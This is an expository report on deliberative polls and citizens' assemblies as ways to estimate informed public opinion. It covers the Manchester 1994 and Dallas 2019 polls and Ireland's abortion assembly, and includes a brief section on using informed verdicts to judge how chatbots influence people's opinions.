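# Deliberative polls and informed-opinion experiments as stand-ins for idealized judgment

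## What does it mean to ask what people would think if they were well informed?

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey the same random sample of the public twice. Between the two surveys, participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the method in 1988. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *What is Deliberative Polling?*, counts more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The lab treats the second-round opinions as those the whole public would hold if it were better informed and more interested.

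A claim about what the public would think if it were well informed is a claim about people who never attended the deliberative poll. Almost nobody in a country gets the briefing booklet or the weekend of discussion, so the second survey stands in for an opinion that most people do not have and probably never will. That makes it odd to try to measure, though it is reasonable to want to know.

### Opinions that rest on very little

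Researchers ask what people would think if they were well informed because people will answer survey questions about subjects they know almost nothing about. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review for a National Academy of Sciences panel, cited a Gallup survey in which 96 percent of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was. A quarter of the sample did not know whether the budget was in balance, another 8 percent wrongly thought it was, and just 3 percent knew both that there was a deficit and roughly how big it was. An older study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, found that people who had the basic facts wrong offered opinions just as often as people who had them right.

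One vote almost never decides anything, so learning about the budget takes more of a citizen's time than the benefit could justify. Political scientists call staying uninformed for this reason "rational ignorance".

Philip Converse, an American political scientist, took the argument further in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen in twenty respondents took the same side two years apart, when ten would have done so by chance. Yet the national totals barely moved, and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, which is strange if people were really changing their minds over time. Converse concluded that part of the public had a fixed view and that everyone else was answering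 more or less at random, giving what he called "non-attitudes".

If a share $p$ of respondents have fixed views and the rest answer at random, the share who land on the same side twice is $p + (1-p)/2$. Setting that equal to 13/20 gives a $p$ of 30 percent. Converse also had a sharper test. On his model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must be answering at random, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. The model fitted the data almost perfectly for the housing and power question and a bit less well for the others, as if a small third group had genuinely changed its mind.

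Many of his colleagues thought this too harsh. Pierce and Rose argued in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) that a person's answers can vary from one interview to the next without the underlying attitude being absent or random. Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson reanalysed the same interviews and attributed the variation mostly to imprecise survey questions. Smith thought that both camps drew the line between attitude and non-attitude much too sharply, but he also held respondents partly responsible. In a 1978 experiment, 4.7 percent of people said "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a liberal–conservative scale, compared with 22.4 percent when the question explicitly offered that answer.

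Researchers still disagree about why survey answers are unstable. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, found that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, and they attributed most of the instability to the opinions themselves rather than the questions. According to *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, an article on the trade site PPC Land, a later Harvard paper, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?*, judged both explanations inadequate. It measured average instability of 23.0 percent across 53 surveys, the article reports, almost exactly what a panel study in Elmira found in 1948.

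This dispute matters only in part for the question here, since even a stable opinion can rest on a false belief about the deficit. It matters because information and discussion act on a real attitude that already exists, whereas if someone has a non-attitude, the event creates the opinion, and there is more reason to worry that a different event would have created a different one.

### Fishkin's proposal

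Fishkin first proposed his remedy, the deliberative poll, in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988 and developed it in a 1991 book, *Democracy and Deliberation*, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling* (2009), an entry in an online catalogue of methods for public participation. He accepted Converse's result almost in full. Time's *Public Opinion*, a report published shortly before the book, quotes him as writing that on many issues about four in five citizens have no stable opinion.

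Fishkin's early plan was for choosing presidents. In a 1992 article for The American Prospect, he proposed bringing a random national sample of 600 people to a single site at the start of the primary season, where they would question the candidates on television and then answer a poll. He wrote that an ordinary poll models what the public thinks, however little attention it has paid, while a deliberative poll models what the public *would* think with more information and time. He contrasted this with the call-in polls that broadcasters were trying out that year. After the State of the Union address, CBS tabulated about 300,000 calls, and 53 percent of the callers said they were worse off than a year before, compared with 32 percent of a random sample asked the same question. The self-selected callers gave a worse picture of the public than the much smaller random sample, and neither group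 had deliberated.

Fishkin and the Washington public television station WETA failed to raise the money in time for 1992, and the first deliberative poll took place in Britain in 1994. Fitts (1993), in *Book Review*, raised two worries about the 1991 version. Candidates could say almost anything about the budget to lay people if no expert was there to challenge them, and giving a tiny sample serious participation might make everyone else's participation decline faster. Fishkin's later design addresses the first worry with panels of opposing experts. The second worry is about democracy, and it could be right without making the poll's estimate less accurate.

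What counts as good conditions? Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, define deliberation as a weighing of competing considerations through discussion that meets five requirements:

- The arguments rest on reasonably accurate facts.
- Opposing arguments answer them.
- Participants listen and talk with civility.
- They judge arguments on the merits and ignore who is making them.
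- Every view that a significant part of the population holds gets some attention.

These are procedural rules that let participants reason from any premises they like and set no standard for how well they reason.

### Three quantities, one of them invisible

Suppose a person $i$ answers a question on a numerical scale, such as rating their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100.

- $A_i$ is the person's actual opinion, the answer they give today.
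- $D_i$ is their deliberated opinion, the answer they give (or would give) after a real deliberative event.
- $I_i$ is their ideal opinion, the answer they would give under ideal conditions.

This report calls the last of these idealized judgment, meaning the judgment a person would reach with full information, clear reasoning and freedom from pressure. Philosophers disagree about how to define these conditions. Nobody has ever met any version of them, so no survey can record a person's idealized judgment, $I_i$.

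A researcher can observe $A_i$ and $D_i$ for everyone who attends, and the hope is that $D_i$ lies near $I_i$. The change that the two surveys record splits like this:

$$D_i - A_i = (I_i - A_i) + (D_i - I_i)$$

The term $(I_i - A_i)$ is what we want to know, the difference between today's opinion and the ideal one. The term $(D_i - I_i)$ is the error of the proxy. Suppose support for the carbon tax rises by 10 points. Ideal reflection might also have raised it by 10 points. It might have raised it by 20, in which case the weekend took people halfway. Or it might have changed nothing, and a slanted booklet caused the whole increase. The survey data would be identical in all three cases.

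So the size of a shift in opinion doesn't by itself show whether a poll has worked. Fishkin makes this point about small shifts in a passage that Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* reproduces. He applies a "deliberative discount" to opinions that people have never tested against opposing arguments, and he lifts it if the opinion survives serious deliberation unchanged.

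People have to argue about the size of the error $(D_i - I_i)$ from indirect evidence. In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, Fishkin (2019) suggests asking whether participants learned anything, whether the discussion avoided distortions and whether there are identifiable reasons behind the final judgments. These checks don't measure how large the error is. The sceptical public opinion scholar Everett Ladd, whom Participedia cites, suspected a "Hawthorne effect", in which people behave differently because they are being studied.

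$D_i$ is attractive because no theorist has to make it up. Fishkin and Luskin stress that anyone who runs a thought experiment about what reasonable citizens would conclude has to stipulate how those citizens reason, and that the stipulations are controversial. A real event replaces the stipulations with what participants actually do, but participants bring their ordinary impatience, loyalties and mistakes.

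### One person's verdict and a public's

Write $\bar{D}$ for the average of $D_i$ over the whole population, including everybody who never attends. This is the public's informed counterfactual verdict: what it would conclude after balanced information and reflection, whether or not it ever gets them. Researchers see only $\bar{D}_S$, the average among the people in their sample. Its distance from the ideal average $\bar{I}$ has two parts:

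$$\bar{D}_S - \bar{I} = (\bar{D}_S - \bar{D}) + (\bar{D} - \bar{I})$$

Fishkin calls the step from the sample to the population the "hypothetical inference", and says it needs a representative sample and credibly good conditions. These two requirements correspond to the two brackets. Statistics can deal with much of $(\bar{D}_S - \bar{D})$. With a true random sample of $n$ people, the margin of error on a percentage is at most about $98/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 4 points for Fishkin's 600 people and 23 points for a panel of eighteen. Real samples do worse because some of the people invited don't come. A larger sample does not reduce $(\bar{D} - \bar{I})$. If the briefing booklet misleads people, it only gives a more precise estimate of the misled opinion.

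Averages also hide a lot of movement. If 20 people in a room of 100 switch from yes to no and another 20 switch from no to yes, the gross change is 40 percent and the net change is zero. Averaging helps in estimating a public's opinion, because coin-flip answers of the kind Converse described tend to cancel out. But a single participant's $D_i$ is measured once, after one weekend with one set of discussion partners, so it may be partly noise. The poll gives no direct evidence about a particular person who stayed at home, and the best available guess is the average among participants who resemble them.

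A well-informed public is usually still divided. If 60 percent favour a carbon tax after deliberating, the other 40 percent have deliberated too, and someone whose own informed view matches theirs is not mistaken just for being in the minority.

### Designs that estimate informed opinion

Deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are all mini-publics, meaning groups of citizens chosen by lot to learn about and discuss a public question. Information experiments and statistical simulations are related methods that don't bring people together for discussion.

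| Design | Who takes part | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, usually a few hundred people | Survey, briefing, small groups, expert panels, second survey, typically over a weekend | Each person's confidential opinion before and after, with no group verdict |
| Citizens' assembly | About 50 to 200 people chosen by lot | Learning and discussion over several weekends | Votes on joint recommendations |
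| Citizens' jury | A small panel chosen by lot, such as eighteen people | The panel questions witnesses or candidates and deliberates | A verdict or vote of the panel |
| Information experiment | Survey respondents whom researchers divide at random | One part gets information and the other does not; nobody discusses it | The difference between the two parts' average opinions |
| Statistical simulation | Nobody new; analysts use an existing survey that includes knowledge questions | Analysts estimate how opinion varies with knowledge, other traits held fixed | A prediction of opinion if everyone knew as much as the best informed |

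These methods do not all estimate the same thing. An assembly that must agree on recommendations gives its members reasons to bargain, and the final vote may be on a text that matches nobody's earlier opinion. Traub writes in *Can We Deliberate, Please?* that Fishkin regards the citizens' assembly as a "debilitated version" of his own method, although Irish assemblies have won a good deal of public trust. An information experiment has a proper comparison group and costs far less, but it leaves out whatever people learn from one another. In a simulation nobody changes their mind. The analyst assumes that an uninformed person, given the facts, would come to think like an informed person of the same age, income and party, which may be false if the two differ in some way the survey did not record.

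### Why the question comes up for AI

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their country should admit more refugees and comes away with a different opinion. It is hard to tell whether the conversation did them good or harm. On a question of fact with an agreed answer, a researcher can check whether the person moved towards it, but this question has no agreed answer. The person's earlier opinion does not settle the matter either, since it may have been a non-attitude or the residue of earlier persuasion. The worry is older than AI. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, whom Fishkin quotes, thought that politicians manufacture the popular will much as advertisers manufacture demand. An informed verdict is one possible standard, and it could in principle be used in benchmarks of AI influence. If $B_i$ is the person's opinion after the chatbot, the influence looks good when $B_i$ is closer than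 their earlier opinion $A_i$ to what they would think on ideal reflection, and bad when it is further away. In practice a researcher will rarely have $I_i$ or even $D_i$ for that person, and will have to use $\bar{D}_S$, the average from a sample of strangers. The researcher must then defend substituting a weekend of discussion for ideal reflection, and other people's average for this person's own view.

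## How is a deliberative poll run, and how far do opinions move?

The organisers of a deliberative poll want its second survey to differ from an ordinary poll only because the participants have learned more and thought harder about the subject. Most of the procedure is there to rule out the many other things that could cause a difference.

### The procedure

Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell designed and held the first deliberative poll, in Manchester in 1994. They describe it and explain their reasoning in *Considered Opinions*. Later polls have followed the same outline.

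1. Researchers draw a random sample of the population. People who volunteer usually care about an issue more than others do, which is what went wrong with the CBS call-in poll of 1992. The problem comes back in a weaker form when people decide whether to accept the invitation. Organisers therefore pay for travel and a hotel, often add a fee, and compare those who came with those who stayed at home.
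2. Interviewers question the whole sample before they invite anyone. A person who is expecting a weekend of debate has a reason to start reading up on the subject, and that would already have altered the baseline.
3. Participants receive briefing materials that set out the arguments for and against each proposal. Left to themselves, people mostly read and watch things they already agree with.
4. Organisers assign participants at random to small groups of ten to twenty, each with a trained moderator. Most people talk politics with people like themselves, and random assignment puts them in a room with people they would never otherwise have met. The moderator makes sure that the group hears the competing arguments.
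5. The small groups agree on questions and put them to panels of opposing experts and politicians. A group of lay people can easily agree on something false, and the panels give them a chance to find out. With both sides on the platform, it is also harder to tune one of them out.
6. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private. Identical wording means that a new answer cannot come from a new question, and because nobody votes or raises a hand, there is less pressure to go along with the room.

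A control group, whose members answer both surveys and do nothing in between, corrects for two errors that these steps miss. News events may have changed everyone's opinions over the same few weeks, and people may answer differently the second time because they have seen the questions before. Not every deliberative poll has a control group.

Luskin and his co-authors count everything from the moment of recruitment as part of the treatment, since many participants begin following the news more closely and arguing with their families weeks before the weekend. They also count the conversations in corridors and bars. The poll measures the combined effect of all this, and a different kind of experiment is needed to find out which part changes people's minds.

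### Crime policy in Manchester, 1994

The Manchester poll asked what Britain should do about rising crime. Interviewers reached 869 people, 74 percent of the sample drawn from the electoral register. They offered each person £50, a weekend in a good hotel and a tour of a television studio, and followed up with many phone calls. In the end 301 people came, about a quarter of the original sample.

Participants were much like those who didn't attend. The two groups differed significantly on 14 of 102 survey items, where chance alone would produce about five, and most of the differences were small. The exception was that participants knew more: on five of the eight factual questions, they were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer before any briefing. Luskin and colleagues point out that this should make the measured effect of the weekend smaller, because people who know more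 have less to learn. It also means the panel was slightly better informed than the public from the start.

The weekend's sessions took about eleven hours. Participants spent five and a half hours in small groups, three hours questioning experts, and two hours questioning members of parliament from the three main parties. The rest was a welcome session and a short documentary.

Participants learned a good deal about the subject. Across four true-or-false questions about the legal system, the average share of correct answers rose from 53.3 to 71.4 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from two questions. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent, and the share who knew that it had more prisoners serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 percent. The share who knew whether a British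 court could pass a death sentence fell from 85 to 80 percent. Scores on general political questions, such as the number of members of parliament, did not improve over the weekend.

Opinions showed a statistically significant net change on 35 of 52 items. Participants became less keen on prison and more protective of suspects' rights. They lost some faith in policing and neighbourhood watch schemes, and put more weight on what parents and schools teach children. Support for reducing crime by tackling unemployment and poverty fell. Luskin and colleagues describe participants as still punitive after the poll, though somewhat less so than when they arrived.

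### Net change and gross change

An average can hide changes in individual opinions, as it did on the death penalty question. Participants rated their agreement with capital punishment for some crimes from 1 to 5. The average was 3.80 before the weekend and 3.79 after it, but 42 percent of participants gave a different answer the second time.

With $A_i$ and $D_i$ again standing for a participant's first and second answers, the two measures for $n$ participants are

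$$\text{net change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (D_i - A_i), \qquad \text{gross change} = \text{the share of participants with } D_i \neq A_i.$$

The table gives both measures for six of the Manchester questions.

| Statement, rated 1 to 5 | Average before | Average after | Changed their answer | Crossed from one side to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death is the right penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 42% | 8% |
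| End the presumption of innocence | 2.66 | 2.64 | 55% | 18% |
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% | 12% |
| Send only dangerous criminals to prison | 3.07 | 3.44 | 62% | 29% |
| Keep the right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60% | 26% |
| Teach children right from wrong | 4.57 | 4.72 | 33% | 2% |

Judging by the net change in Manchester, the country would vote the same way on hanging after deliberating. The gross change was larger, so a person's opinion today is a much less reliable guide to that same person's informed opinion.

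A serious weakness of gross change, though, is that random answering inflates it. A person who picks blindly among five options on both occasions has an 80 percent chance of giving two different answers and a 32 percent chance of landing on opposite sides. Luskin and colleagues call it "astonishing" that more than 20 percent of participants crossed sides completely on some questions, and they estimate that real changes of mind could plausibly produce about 30 percent at most, which is roughly what random guessing would produce. Some of the movement on unfamiliar legal questions is probably the instability that Converse found in ordinary surveys, where no deliberation took place.

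This problem mostly doesn't affect net change, because blind guesses cancel out in the average. The average answer on sending only dangerous criminals to prison rose by 0.37 points, which guessing can't explain. The largest possible shift on a five-point scale is 4 points, which would require everyone to start at one end and finish at the other. Luskin and colleagues regard a shift of 1 point as close to unattainable, and ten of their questions moved by 0.35 or more. The average shift across the five-point questions, ignoring direction, was about 0.2 points, equivalent to half a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

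The poll's main weakness is that it had no control group, so it cannot show directly that the weekend caused the shifts. Luskin and colleagues answer that nothing obvious in the news could have caused them. They also point to later polls. The National Issues Convention, which brought a national sample of Americans to Austin, Texas, in January 1996, had two comparison samples, and most of the participants' shifts remained after the researchers subtracted the changes in those samples. Electric utility companies then sponsored eight regional U.S. polls on future energy supply, with different participants and mostly different experts, and the results were broadly the same each time. These similar results make it unlikely that one persuasive speaker or one unusual crowd was responsible. They are weaker evidence about the effects of anything all eight polls shared, such as the format.

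### Learning or following the group?

People might also have shifted because they conformed to the views of others at their table. Luskin and colleagues tested this across the twenty small groups using five summary scores, one each for punishment, the social causes of crime, police powers, procedural rights and self-protection, which gave 100 combinations of group and issue. If group pressure were driving the results, groups should have moved further in the direction they already leaned, and their members' views should have become more alike.

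Groups did not consistently become more extreme or more alike in their opinions. The group's average moved further from the midpoint of the scale in 46 of the 100 cases, and further from the whole sample's starting average in 51. Opinions within the group drew closer together in 53. Coin tosses would give roughly the same numbers, but the results differed greatly between issues. All twenty groups moved further from the midpoint on the social causes of crime, and none did on police powers.

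The researchers then tried to explain each participant's movement with a regression:

$$P_2 - P_1 = a + b\,I_2 + c\,(P_1 - G_1) + e$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the participant's scores before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1. $I_2$ is the share of seven factual questions the participant got right at the end, $G_1$ is the average starting score of the other people in the group, and $e$ is everything the equation leaves out. A negative $c$ means people moved towards their group.

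The group's starting position seems to have had only a small effect on participants' opinions. When the researchers entered $P_1$ and $G_1$ separately, the group's starting position made a significant difference on only two of the five issues. Moving a participant from the group with the lowest starting average to the one with the highest would have shifted their opinion by about 4 percent of the scale. The estimates of $c$ run from −0.21 to −0.53, which seems to show that people who started far from their group closed a good part of the distance. But $P_1$ appears on both sides of the equation used to estimate $c$. Anyone who gave an unusually extreme answer the first time, perhaps by accident, will tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, which looks the same as moving towards the group.

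Knowledge predicted opinion change somewhat better. On four of the five issues, a participant who got all seven questions right moved 7 to 10 percent of the scale further than one who got none right, and in the same direction as the sample as a whole. Knowledge made no difference on the fifth issue, the social causes of crime. Education had no significant effect on how far participants moved on any issue.

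$I_2$ measures what people knew at the end, not how much they had gained. Luskin and colleagues sensibly chose this measure because anyone who arrived knowing all seven answers could not show any gain on such a short quiz, however much they learned. But it also counts people who were already well informed as learners. The result therefore shows that the most knowledgeable people changed their opinions most, but not that their knowledge caused the change.

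### America in One Room, 2019

The best-known recent deliberative poll took place over a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019, before the American presidential primaries. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from its standing national panel, and all but three stayed to the end. It also recruited a control group of 844, who answered the same questions but received no briefing. Participants rated 47 policy proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend.

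Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. For each one, at least 15 percent of each party had to be at opposite ends of the scale before the event, and a majority of each party had to be on the same side as its own extreme. On 22 of the 26, the average Republican and the average Democrat were closer together after the weekend. The change was statistically significant in 19 cases, counting one where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. The control group hardly moved, which matters because proposals picked for having a big gap in one survey would tend to have a slightly smaller one in the next anyway.

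| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
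| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.59 → 4.98 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.07 → 3.26 |

Some of these shifts are very large by the standards of public opinion. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before they could apply for legal residence fell from 79 percent before the weekend to 40 percent after it. Democratic support for the newborns' bond, which a Democratic candidate was campaigning on at the time, fell from 62 to 21 percent. Fishkin and colleagues report that Democrats worried about the cost of such plans given the national debt, and that people from parts of the country where living costs are lower questioned a single national minimum wage.

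The headline shifts are not typical even of this event. Averaged over the 26 most divisive proposals, the Republican position moved by about 1.1 points and the Democratic one by about 0.7, and the gap between the parties fell by roughly a quarter, from about 3.9 points to 3.0. On the other 21 proposals, where the parties were less divided to begin with, they moved significantly closer on only five.

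Fishkin and colleagues count 21 of the 26 proposals on which only one party moderated. On refugees, Democrats moved further from the centre, but the gap narrowed because Republicans moved towards them by more. Both parties turned against the newborns' bond, which Democrats had initially supported more. On the Green New Deal and on oil and gas, the gap widened slightly, but not significantly.

They also found that people who began at 0 and people who began at 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone at 10 can only stay put or come down, so any change counts as moderation. The better evidence is that these participants also moved significantly more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes.

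Participants also came to feel warmer toward the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' rating of Democrats by 14, while the control group's ratings stayed flat.

### A year later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event, and just before and just after the November election. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a single score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend in Dallas, participants had moved to the left on average in four of the five policy areas and to the right on the economy. Much of this shift had disappeared by July. Some difference from the first survey remained, but the long-term effect on policy opinions seemed to disappear once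 the researchers adjusted for changes in the control group.

The effects on engagement lasted longer. Ten months later, participants were more likely than the control group to say that their political opinions were worth listening to, and they followed the campaign more closely. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although they had been no more likely to know this on the last day of the event. General political knowledge followed the same pattern in Manchester, where it did not improve over the weekend but had risen significantly when interviewers returned about ten months later. In both cases, participants seem to have paid more attention to politics after they went home.

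The result on voting is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues checked whether the two groups had lost people at different rates, and found that the demographic make-up of both had stayed stable. They also trained a statistical model on the control group to predict votes from people's 2019 answers. It predicted most participants' votes well, but underestimated support for Biden among those whose policy views had started slightly left of centre.

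They attribute the gap to a "civic awakening" set off by the weekend, which then led people to vote in line with their policy views. The measured pathways account for only a small part of the gap. A 24-point difference in the lead corresponds to about 12 points in Biden's share of the vote, if every change is a switch between the two candidates. The weekend's shift in policy opinions accounted for about 2 points, or about 6 among people with middling scores. Participants in that middle range were also 6.4 points more likely than their counterparts in the control group to say they intended to vote, but the standard error was 4.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. The stronger evidence on turnout comes from an analysis of indirect effects through political attention, confidence and knowledge, which assumes that nothing unmeasured influenced both those attitudes and the decision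 to vote.

Policy opinions lasted better after another poll in the series. The organisers ran this one, on election reform, online in 2022 with more than 500 participants and a control group. Its follow-up report, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, gives results from three surveys.

| Proposal | Before | End of event | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people leaving prison (support) | 50% | 65% | 58% |
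| Let parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls (opposition) | 49% | 72% | 59% |
| Ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries (support) | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots (support) | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Make each state's chief election officer non-partisan (support) | 49% | 54% | 54% |

Around half of the larger shifts remained after three months, and the smaller ones remained in full. This probably overstates how well the shifts lasted, because the report lists only the policy changes that were still significant after three months. Three months is also a much shorter test than ten months, and the Dallas participants lived through a presidential campaign and a pandemic after they went home.

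Fishkin and colleagues say that it doesn't matter for public consultation if opinions drift back after the event, because the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is fair, since people who have forgotten the arguments or gone back to one-sided news are no longer well informed, and their later answers are a poor guide to the public's informed verdict. But we would also expect opinions to drift back if the event had swept people along for a weekend, so we can't tell from the reversion alone which explanation is right. Anyone using a poll to estimate informed opinion therefore has to take the survey at the end of the event as the result and defend the conditions that produced it.

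### What a typical poll finds

The Manchester and Dallas polls are famous partly because opinions moved so much there, so it helps to look at many polls together. In *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, Han, Fishkin and Luskin reviewed 22 deliberative polls from around the world. They found that significant net change was far more common than not, though the amount varied by issue and setting. Two of the three have spent their careers on the method and may favor it, but their conclusion matches the results of the individual polls.

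*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses opinion shifts from four large American polls, held between 2019 and 2023 and covering 65 proposals, as a yardstick for the influence of chatbots. On average, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0 to 10 scale, and the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of their spread, fell by 0.13. The parties converged much more, by 0.9 points, on the 26 divisive proposals in Dallas. More than half of the 65 proposals concerned the behaviour of AI chatbots, a subject on which the parties presumably differed less to begin with.

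Recent polls still report large shifts in opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) covered a gathering of Pennsylvania voters held some months after the presidential election. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* reports that among 175 registered voters, support for defending Taiwan militarily against a Chinese invasion rose from 35 to 69 percent, support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 25 to 50 percent, and support for free college tuition fell from 59 to 47 percent. These are a few results from 65 proposals, and announcements tend to lead with the largest changes. The announcement also compares participants only with their own earlier answers, and with 175 people the margin of error on any single percentage is about 7 points.

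In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran another national poll, this time with control groups, on state regulation of automated decision-making. According to its report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country took part, along with 52 from Colorado, whose AI law supplied the proposals. With so few people from Colorado, an estimate for the state could be off by as much as 14 points.

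The largest recent dataset also helps show how much gross change comes from deliberation and how much from asking people twice, which Manchester left open. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta, a 2022 poll of 6,342 people in 32 countries on safety in virtual worlds and a 2023 poll of 1,529 people on generative AI. In both, the researchers randomly assigned people either to deliberate or only to answer the two surveys.

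Goyal and colleagues measured how far deliberation rearranged people relative to one another. Take any two people and ask which of them supports a proposal more. If the answer is the same before and after, the pair is concordant, and if it flips, the pair is discordant. Ignoring ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

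$\tau$ equals 1 if participants stay in the same order, even when everybody moves two points to the left and the net change is large. If supporters and opponents swap places, the net change is zero but $\tau$ is well below 1.

People who deliberated changed their answers more than people in the control group on 97 percent of the questions in the 2022 poll and 93 percent in the 2023 poll. So deliberation produces gross change beyond ordinary survey noise, which the Manchester poll could not establish. Some of the extra change may not reflect careful thought, because people who came away confused would also change their answers. The researchers left out anybody who answered "no opinion" in either survey, so the result covers only people who gave an opinion both times.

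The spread of opinion changed less predictably, narrowing on some questions and widening on others after people deliberated. In the control groups, opinions consistently converged, although nobody had read a briefing or discussed anything. So if opinions converge in a poll without a control group, part of the effect may come from asking the same people the same questions twice.

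## Does the wider public come to agree with citizens' assemblies?

Most deliberative polls don't show what the rest of the country would have thought after the same weekend. Citizens' assemblies sometimes allow a rough test, because governments occasionally put an assembly's proposal to a referendum. Ireland has done this several times, and its voters have approved some proposals comfortably and rejected others by more than two to one.

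### An assembly as a measuring instrument

A citizens' assembly is smaller than a deliberative poll and lasts much longer. The Irish assembly of 2016–18 had 99 members and a chair, and it spent five weekends on abortion alone. The extra time should bring members closer to a fully informed view, but in most other ways an assembly is a worse measure of opinion.

A percentage from a 99-person assembly has a margin of error of about 10 points even if the sample is perfectly random, and members drop out. *Evaluation Report of the Irish Citizens’ Assembly on Gender Equality* (Suiter, Park and colleagues, 2021) found that organisers had to replace 37 of the 99 members of the 2020–21 assembly and that only 38 people attended every meeting.

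Members also help to write the proposals they vote on. The gender equality assembly narrowed more than 500 possible recommendations to 45 through small-group priorities, surveys and online polls. One of them was that the constitution should refer explicitly to gender equality. In an online poll, 84 of 85 members agreed to put it on the ballot, and 96.6 percent then voted for it. The Citizens' Assembly (2023) attributes the large majorities for most items to this filtering. A 97 percent vote is therefore weaker evidence of informed opinion here than in a deliberative poll, where participants rate proposals that somebody else chose. But an assembly can also propose something no politician had thought to offer.

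The assembly's final vote is a public event, although Irish members cast secret ballots. Members know that parliament and the press are waiting for the result, and some may consider its effect when they vote.

The before-and-after comparison is weaker too. Organisers of a deliberative poll question people before inviting them, but the researchers who studied the 2016–18 assembly had to agree their questions with its chair and secretariat, who didn't let them ask members about abortion until the third weekend.

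### How far members' opinions moved

Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020), in *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*, surveyed the members twice each weekend. Since 1983 the Irish constitution had protected the right to life of the unborn, which amounted to a ban on abortion. The researchers asked members whether this protection should stay unchanged. At about the same time, they surveyed 1,029 adults by telephone about how they would vote in a referendum to repeal the ban.

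| View | Public, February–March 2017 | Members, start of third weekend | Members, end of fifth weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| For change | 38% | 62% | 86% |
| Undecided | 23% | 28% | 5% |
| Against change | 23% | 9% | 6% |
| No answer | 16% | 1% | 3% |

Support for change rose by 24 points in three weekends, almost entirely because undecided members made up their minds. Members without a university degree changed their views more than graduates did. This fits *Changing hats* (Hughes and Pollard, 2014), which reviewed earlier research and concluded that people change their opinions more readily on issues they haven't already thought about.

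The members differed from the public well before the end. Among people who took a side, 87 percent of members wanted change at the start of the third weekend, compared with 62 percent of the public. The first two weekends could have caused some of that difference, so the researchers also looked at a broader question that they could ask from the beginning, whether the constitution in general should change. On the first morning, 53 percent of members said yes, almost the same as the public's 52 percent. But only 5 percent of members said no, compared with 22 percent of the public, and members were much more likely to be undecided.

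So the problem was more that the assembly had too few opponents than that it had too many supporters. Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives stayed away because they felt out of step with the mood in the media. The organisers also excluded anybody who had campaigned on the issue or planned to, which was a sensible way to avoid conflict but may have put off people with firm views.

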